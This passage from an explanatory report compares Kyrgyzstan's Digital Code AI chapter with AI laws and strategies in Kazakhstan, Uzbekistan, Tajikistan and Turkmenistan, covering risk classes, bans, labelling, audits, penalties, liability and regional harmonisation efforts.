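According to ICNL, state digital services must go through testing on a common platform before launch, and their regulator can assess their resilience and issue binding orders. If a public hospital's triage tool is part of such a service, it might therefore face an outside check that the bank's model does not.

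The known fines are small, and no source lists a penalty for breaching the AI chapter. ICNL says that reporting an incident late may lead to administrative liability, but it gives no amount. Damages could cost an owner much more than a fine, but to win them a customer would have to prove what the model did, and the owner holds most of the evidence.

Even after the Code was signed, the minister responsible for digital development, Azamat Zhamangulov, was not satisfied with the legal position. *Legal regulation remains weak point in AI implementation* (Osmonalieva, 2025) reports his remarks at a forum in December 2025. He acknowledged that the Code was meant to solve some of the problems, but said that lawmaking lagged well behind technology and that the legal framework had to be ready for the next two or three years. He also expected the capacity and infrastructure for AI in state agencies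 and businesses to become available in 2026. The ministry had made the same complaint about slow lawmaking when it argued for a code.

Little is known yet about how the AI duties work in practice. The investment agency's guide, current to June 2026, explains companies' data duties under the Code but does not mention AI or automated decisions. In October 2026, Kabar reported that Piret Hirv of Estonia's e-Governance Academy had called for human control over AI, and for conditions that make AI safe to use as well as legal rules. There is no known completed assessment, published technical documentation or enforcement case for an AI system from 2026. Some may exist but be hard to find, since each owner publishes separately and no source mentions a central register where a customer could look.

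## How the Code compares with AI rules elsewhere in Central Asia

Kyrgyzstan regulates AI in one chapter of its Digital Code, while Kazakhstan has a separate AI law. Tajikistan has a strategy that sets goals for the government but gives individuals, such as rejected loan applicants, nothing to rely on in court. Turkmenistan is still drafting its own strategy. Uzbekistan has no AI act, but it has added binding AI rules to an older law on information technology and issued non-binding ethics guidance.

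| State | Main instrument in late 2026 | Legal form | Signed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan | AI chapter of the Digital Code | Chapter in a code | 31 July 2025 (probably) | About 31 January 2026, possibly later |
| Kazakhstan | Law *On Artificial Intelligence* | Separate AI law | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 |
| Uzbekistan | Amendments to the law *On Informatization* | AI provisions in a general law, plus ethics rules | 21 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 |
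| Tajikistan | AI strategy to 2040 | Strategy | – | – |
| Turkmenistan | Draft AI strategy | None in force | – | – |

### Kazakhstan's AI law and the Kyrgyz AI chapter

In the next table, the Kazakh column follows an unofficial English translation of Kazakhstan's AI law. The Kyrgyz column follows the explanatory note, ICNL's slides and 24.kg's reports, which give no article numbers for the AI chapter.

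| | Kyrgyzstan | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Not known | Imitation of human cognitive functions, with comparable or better results (Art. 1) |
| Risk levels | Ordinary and high-danger | Minimal, medium and high (Art. 17) |
| Who assigns them | The owner | The owner or holder (Art. 17) |
| Banned uses | "Unacceptable risk", only in the slides | Seven listed capabilities (Art. 17) |
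| Labelling | Systems that interact with people must disclose AI | Notice of AI in goods and services; marks on synthetic content (Art. 21) |
| Owners' duties | Safety assessment for all; most other duties for high-danger systems | Risk management, security, documentation and user support for all (Arts. 15 and 18) |
| Supervision | No named AI regulator | A central executive body (Art. 13) |
| Penalties | No known AI-specific fine | Set by other laws (Art. 30) |

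Kazakhstan defines AI broadly, but the duties apply to AI *systems*. Under Article 1, a system runs on one or more AI models, which must be able to adapt and learn from experience. The customs-duty program in the earlier example does not learn, so it is probably not an AI system in Kazakhstan. The authorised state body also approves criteria for deciding what counts as an AI system (Article 13), which should help owners who are unsure.

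Both countries let the people who run AI systems classify them. Kazakhstan's law names two such parties, the *собственник*, who has title to the system, and the *владелец*, or holder. Kyrgyz law uses the word *владелец* for an AI system's owner. A Kazakh bank that rents a credit model would be the holder, and the vendor would also have duties if it kept title.

Kazakhstan's law covers developers less well. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, point out that it does not define developers, distributors or integrators. They expect this to make it very difficult to divide liability between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, a local integrator and the Kazakh owner. The Kyrgyz Code seems to have much the same gap.

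The two countries' tests for risk differ more than the names of their classes suggest. In Kazakhstan the class depends on what the "disruption or termination" of a system could cause. A hospital's triage tool would be high-risk because people could die if it failed. A bank's credit model would be medium-risk because, if it stopped working, the bank would be less efficient and some customers might lose money. But a credit model can also discriminate against women while running smoothly, and the Kazakh test doesn't cover that harm unless "disruption" includes bad output. The Kyrgyz test is whether the *use* of AI increases the risk to constitutional rights, among other interests. This test has trouble with baselines, but it gives a better reason to put the credit model in the top class.

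Kazakhstan also grades systems by autonomy. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes its own decisions, but a person can correct or cancel them. In a high-autonomy system, nobody can. The law leaves special rules for high-autonomy systems to other legislation. The Kyrgyz chapter has no known equivalent.

#### Bans and labelling

Article 17 bans AI systems that can do any of the following:

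- manipulate people so that they cannot make informed decisions, or push them into harmful ones
- exploit a person's vulnerability, such as age or disability, to cause harm
- rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, unless a law allows it
- collect or process personal data unlawfully
- classify people by biometric data in order to discriminate against them
- detect emotions without consent, unless a law allows it
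- create and distribute output that Kazakh law prohibits.

An owner can check a system against this list much more easily than against a ban on "unacceptable risk". But read literally, the third ban could cover credit scoring, which rates people by known and predicted characteristics. Kazakh lawyers do not seem to read it that way. Khamidullina and Greshnikov use credit scoring as a typical example of AI in finance and discuss who is liable when it goes wrong, without suggesting that it is illegal.

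Kazakhstan also goes further than Kyrgyzstan on labelling. Sellers must tell users when AI has produced goods or provided services. Synthetic content must carry both a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can easily notice. The law defines such content as images, video, audio or text that simulate a real person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or events that never happened. An invented video of a politician therefore needs a label, but an AI-written product description probably needs only the general notice that AI was used. No account of the Kyrgyz AI chapter mentions marks on generated content.

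#### Duties, supervision and penalties

Owners and holders of AI systems in Kazakhstan must manage each system's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update their risk analysis at least once a year. The known summary of the Kyrgyz Cabinet resolution does not mention an interval for updates. The Kyrgyz rules are stricter about publication, because owners must publish test results for high-danger systems and Kazakhstan's AI law has no similar requirement.

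Kazakhstan relies more on audits. Sectoral agencies publish lists of "trusted" high-risk systems, and an owner who wants a system listed must first have someone else audit it (Article 19). The auditor checks, among other things, the quality and lawfulness of the training data and whether the system has any banned capability. Joining a list is voluntary, but Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that audits are mandatory for high-risk systems that count as critical information infrastructure.

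Kazakhstan's fines are in Article 641-1 of its Code on Administrative Offences, according to *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence* (Rustembekova and Zhagalov, 2026). Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider the fines insignificant for medium and large businesses and think damage to a bank's reputation could matter more.

Victims who want compensation must claim under the Civil Code, which has no special rule for AI. Khamidullina and Greshnikov think it virtually impossible at present to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for harm from multi-layered machine learning. Rustembekova and Zhagalov would solve this by amending Article 917 so that the owner or operator pays regardless of fault, except where there was force majeure or the victim acted intentionally. In Kyrgyzstan, a court might reach a similar rule through the phrase "increased danger"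 without any amendment, though this is untested.

Kazakhstan has started to add rules for particular sectors. A bill on AI in medicine passed its first reading on 25 November 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation*. Separate draft rules from the health ministry would require clinical testing, a register of approved applications and safety monitoring. Under these rules, a hospital's triage tool could face an outside check before use. About 75% of banks already use AI, but the financial regulator does not intend to add constraints until there are uniform global standards.

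### What Kazakhstan's Digital Code adds

Kazakhstan's Digital Code, dated 9 January 2026, is closer in form to the Kyrgyz Code, but it works alongside a separate AI law. Its main AI provision is a right to challenge algorithmic or automated decisions. Authorised specialists must take part in the review, according to the government's announcement, *President Signs the Digital Code of Kazakhstan* (2026). This is somewhat stronger than the Kyrgyz right to have a human take part, since a specialist is more likely to understand what went wrong. But Rustembekova and Zhagalov warn that the procedure for getting access to a model, the standards for expert evaluation and the limits of judicial review are undefined.

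According to the same announcement, Kazakhstan's Digital Code limits biometric identification to cases set out in law and gives people rights to delete their data, anonymise them or restrict their processing. Khamidullina and Greshnikov report that a third act, the personal data law, now forbids automated processing that changes a person's legal rights unless the person explicitly consents. It also forbids untargeted collection of personal data from public sources to build databases, which affects anyone who trains a model on scraped web pages.

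Lawyers writing for Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, found "systemic inconsistencies" in the new framework, which includes the AI law, the Digital Code and the amended data law. Their main example, recommendation feeds in online shops, concerns a problem within the AI law itself. They argue that a shop cannot class its feed as low-autonomy just because the customer decides what to buy. The human who makes the final choice must be on the owner's side, they say, and no employee approves a feed that appears within milliseconds.

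They seem to be right about that, but even if a shop wins the argument, Article 17 still bars it from running a manipulative feed. The lawyers describe the article's bans as aimed mainly at high-autonomy systems, but the text applies them to every AI system.

### Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan's undated *Recommendations for ethics in the use of artificial intelligence technologies* contains eleven non-binding principles, including proportionality, non-discrimination and constant human oversight. Under these, AI decisions in education, health care, employment, banking and the courts should be especially clear, and people should be able to object to biased or unjustified ones and ask the authorities for a review.

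The binding rules come from Law No. O'RQ-1115 of 21 January 2026. According to Gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this law amended the law *On Informatization* to define AI, set general principles and clarify the powers of the responsible state body. The definition resembles Kazakhstan's but mentions independent learning.

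The most important rule in the Uzbek law is that decisions that have legal consequences or affect human rights and freedoms may not rest solely on an AI system's conclusions, as Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan tightens oversight of AI with penalties for data misuse* (2026) reported. Uzbekistan therefore requires a human to be involved from the start, while in Kyrgyzstan the data principal has to ask for one and can do so only after the decision. The Uzbek rule is stronger, although an official could probably satisfy it by approving whatever the system recommends.

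Kun.uz also reported fines of 20.6 million to 41.2 million Uzbek soums (very roughly $1,600 to $3,300) for using AI to process personal data unlawfully or for spreading such data. The minimum is about twice the known Kyrgyz maximum, but Kun.uz mentions no separate fine for leaving a decision entirely to AI.

Uzbekistan has since made some of its ethics rules binding too. The law firm MoFo lists a ministerial order on ethics in developing and using AI, in effect from 17 June 2026, which supplements the January law. It is unclear how much of the order repeats the earlier recommendations.

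### Tajikistan and Turkmenistan

Tajikistan's strategy covers AI in public administration, health care, agriculture, environmental protection and information security, but as a strategy it does not impose duties on a company that runs a credit model. An official presented it in April 2026 as the first document of its kind in Central Asia, according to Khovar's *Tajikistan Adopts AI Development Strategy Through 2040* (2026). That claim makes sense if the official meant the strategy to 2040 that the Tajik government approved in 2022, but it cannot be right for a 2026 document, because Kazakhstan already had an AI development concept for 2024–2029.

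Turkmenistan has not got that far and has no AI rules of its own yet. Officials and experts reviewed a draft national AI strategy at a workshop in Ashgabat on 20 May 2026, according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026). Nebitgaz's *The President Approved the State Program* (2026) reported in September that the digital economy programme for 2026–2028 still lists the strategy as something to develop. In November, UNDP and the Supreme Court held a seminar on AI and human rights safeguards, according to Telecompaper's *Turkmenistan, UNDP discuss AI safeguards in public sector*. The government also planned to propose an international code on the peaceful use of AI in diplomacy at the United Nations, according to the Embassy of Turkmenistan in Armenia's *Turkmenistan is initiating the development of an International code* (2026).

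### Who was first?

Kyrgyzstan signed its Code about three and a half months before Kazakhstan signed its AI law, so it was the first of the two to enact general rules on AI. Khamidullina and Greshnikov call Kazakhstan's law the first *specialised* legislative act on AI in the Eurasian Economic Union, whose members are Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. That description can still be correct, because the Kyrgyz Code mostly covers subjects other than AI.

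Kazakhstan's law is better described as the first separate law to regulate AI across a whole member state. Russia has had a federal law on an experimental regime for AI in Moscow since 2020, and that would ordinarily count as a specialised act.

The order is different for the dates the rules took effect. Kazakhstan's law applied from 18 January 2026, Uzbekistan's amendments from 21 January, and the Kyrgyz Code probably from 31 January or somewhat later. Kyrgyzstan was therefore probably first to sign its rules and third to apply them. A gap of two weeks has little practical importance, but any claim that a country was "first" needs to specify whether it refers to signing or taking effect.

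### Moves towards common rules

On 28 September 2026, officials, companies and business associations from the region met in Astana to discuss two drafts (Kemelova, 2026, *Central Asian Countries Discuss Common Digital Economy and AI Rules*). The first, an agreement on digital policy and AI governance, would gradually make the five countries' systems compatible, for example through mutual recognition of electronic signatures, while each country kept its own laws. The second, a code of ethics for AI, would be a recommendation, with no common regulator or mandatory certification. Both were proposals for a regional business agenda for 2027 and are still some way from a treaty.

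Kemelova does not name the Kyrgyz Code or any other national law as a model. The draft ethics code has more in common with the neighbours' rules. One of its principles, close to Uzbekistan's ban, is that an algorithm should not decide alone on matters that significantly affect a person's rights. Its list of unacceptable practices includes manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and unlawful use of personal data, all of which Kazakhstan prohibits. Similar wording is common in AI ethics documents, so these similarities are weak evidence of borrowing.

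At a meeting of the Parliamentary Assembly of Turkic States (TurkPA) in Bishkek on 20 October 2026, the speaker of Kazakhstan's parliament, Aibek Dadebai, proposed a model digital code for member countries "based on Kazakhstan's experience", according to Nomad's *Спикер Курултая выступил на заседании ТюркПА в Бишкеке* (2026). The Kyrgyz Code was therefore not the model, although it was older than Kazakhstan's. Dadebai wanted the model code to give Turkic countries a common set of concepts and terms for digital law.

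Kyrgyzstan could still influence the text, since it took over the assembly's chair at that meeting and made digitalisation and AI its priorities, Vecherniy Bishkek reported. But the Kyrgyz speaker, Marlen Mamataliev, called on members to write TurkPA's model laws into national legislation and apply them, according to Kabar. If Dadebai's proposal succeeded and the Kyrgyz parliament followed Mamataliev's advice, Kyrgyzstan might have to revise its Code to match one derived from Kazakhstan's.

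A model code would also leave out much of Central Asia. According to Kabar, the Turkish speaker was still urging Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan to join the assembly at the time of the meeting, and Tajikistan is not a Turkic state. In Bishkek, Tanzila Narbaeva, who chairs Uzbekistan's Senate, proposed a looser alternative. Kabar reported that she called for common recommendations on human oversight, transparent decisions, non-discrimination and the right to appeal. Kyrgyzstan could accept those without changing how it classifies AI systems.
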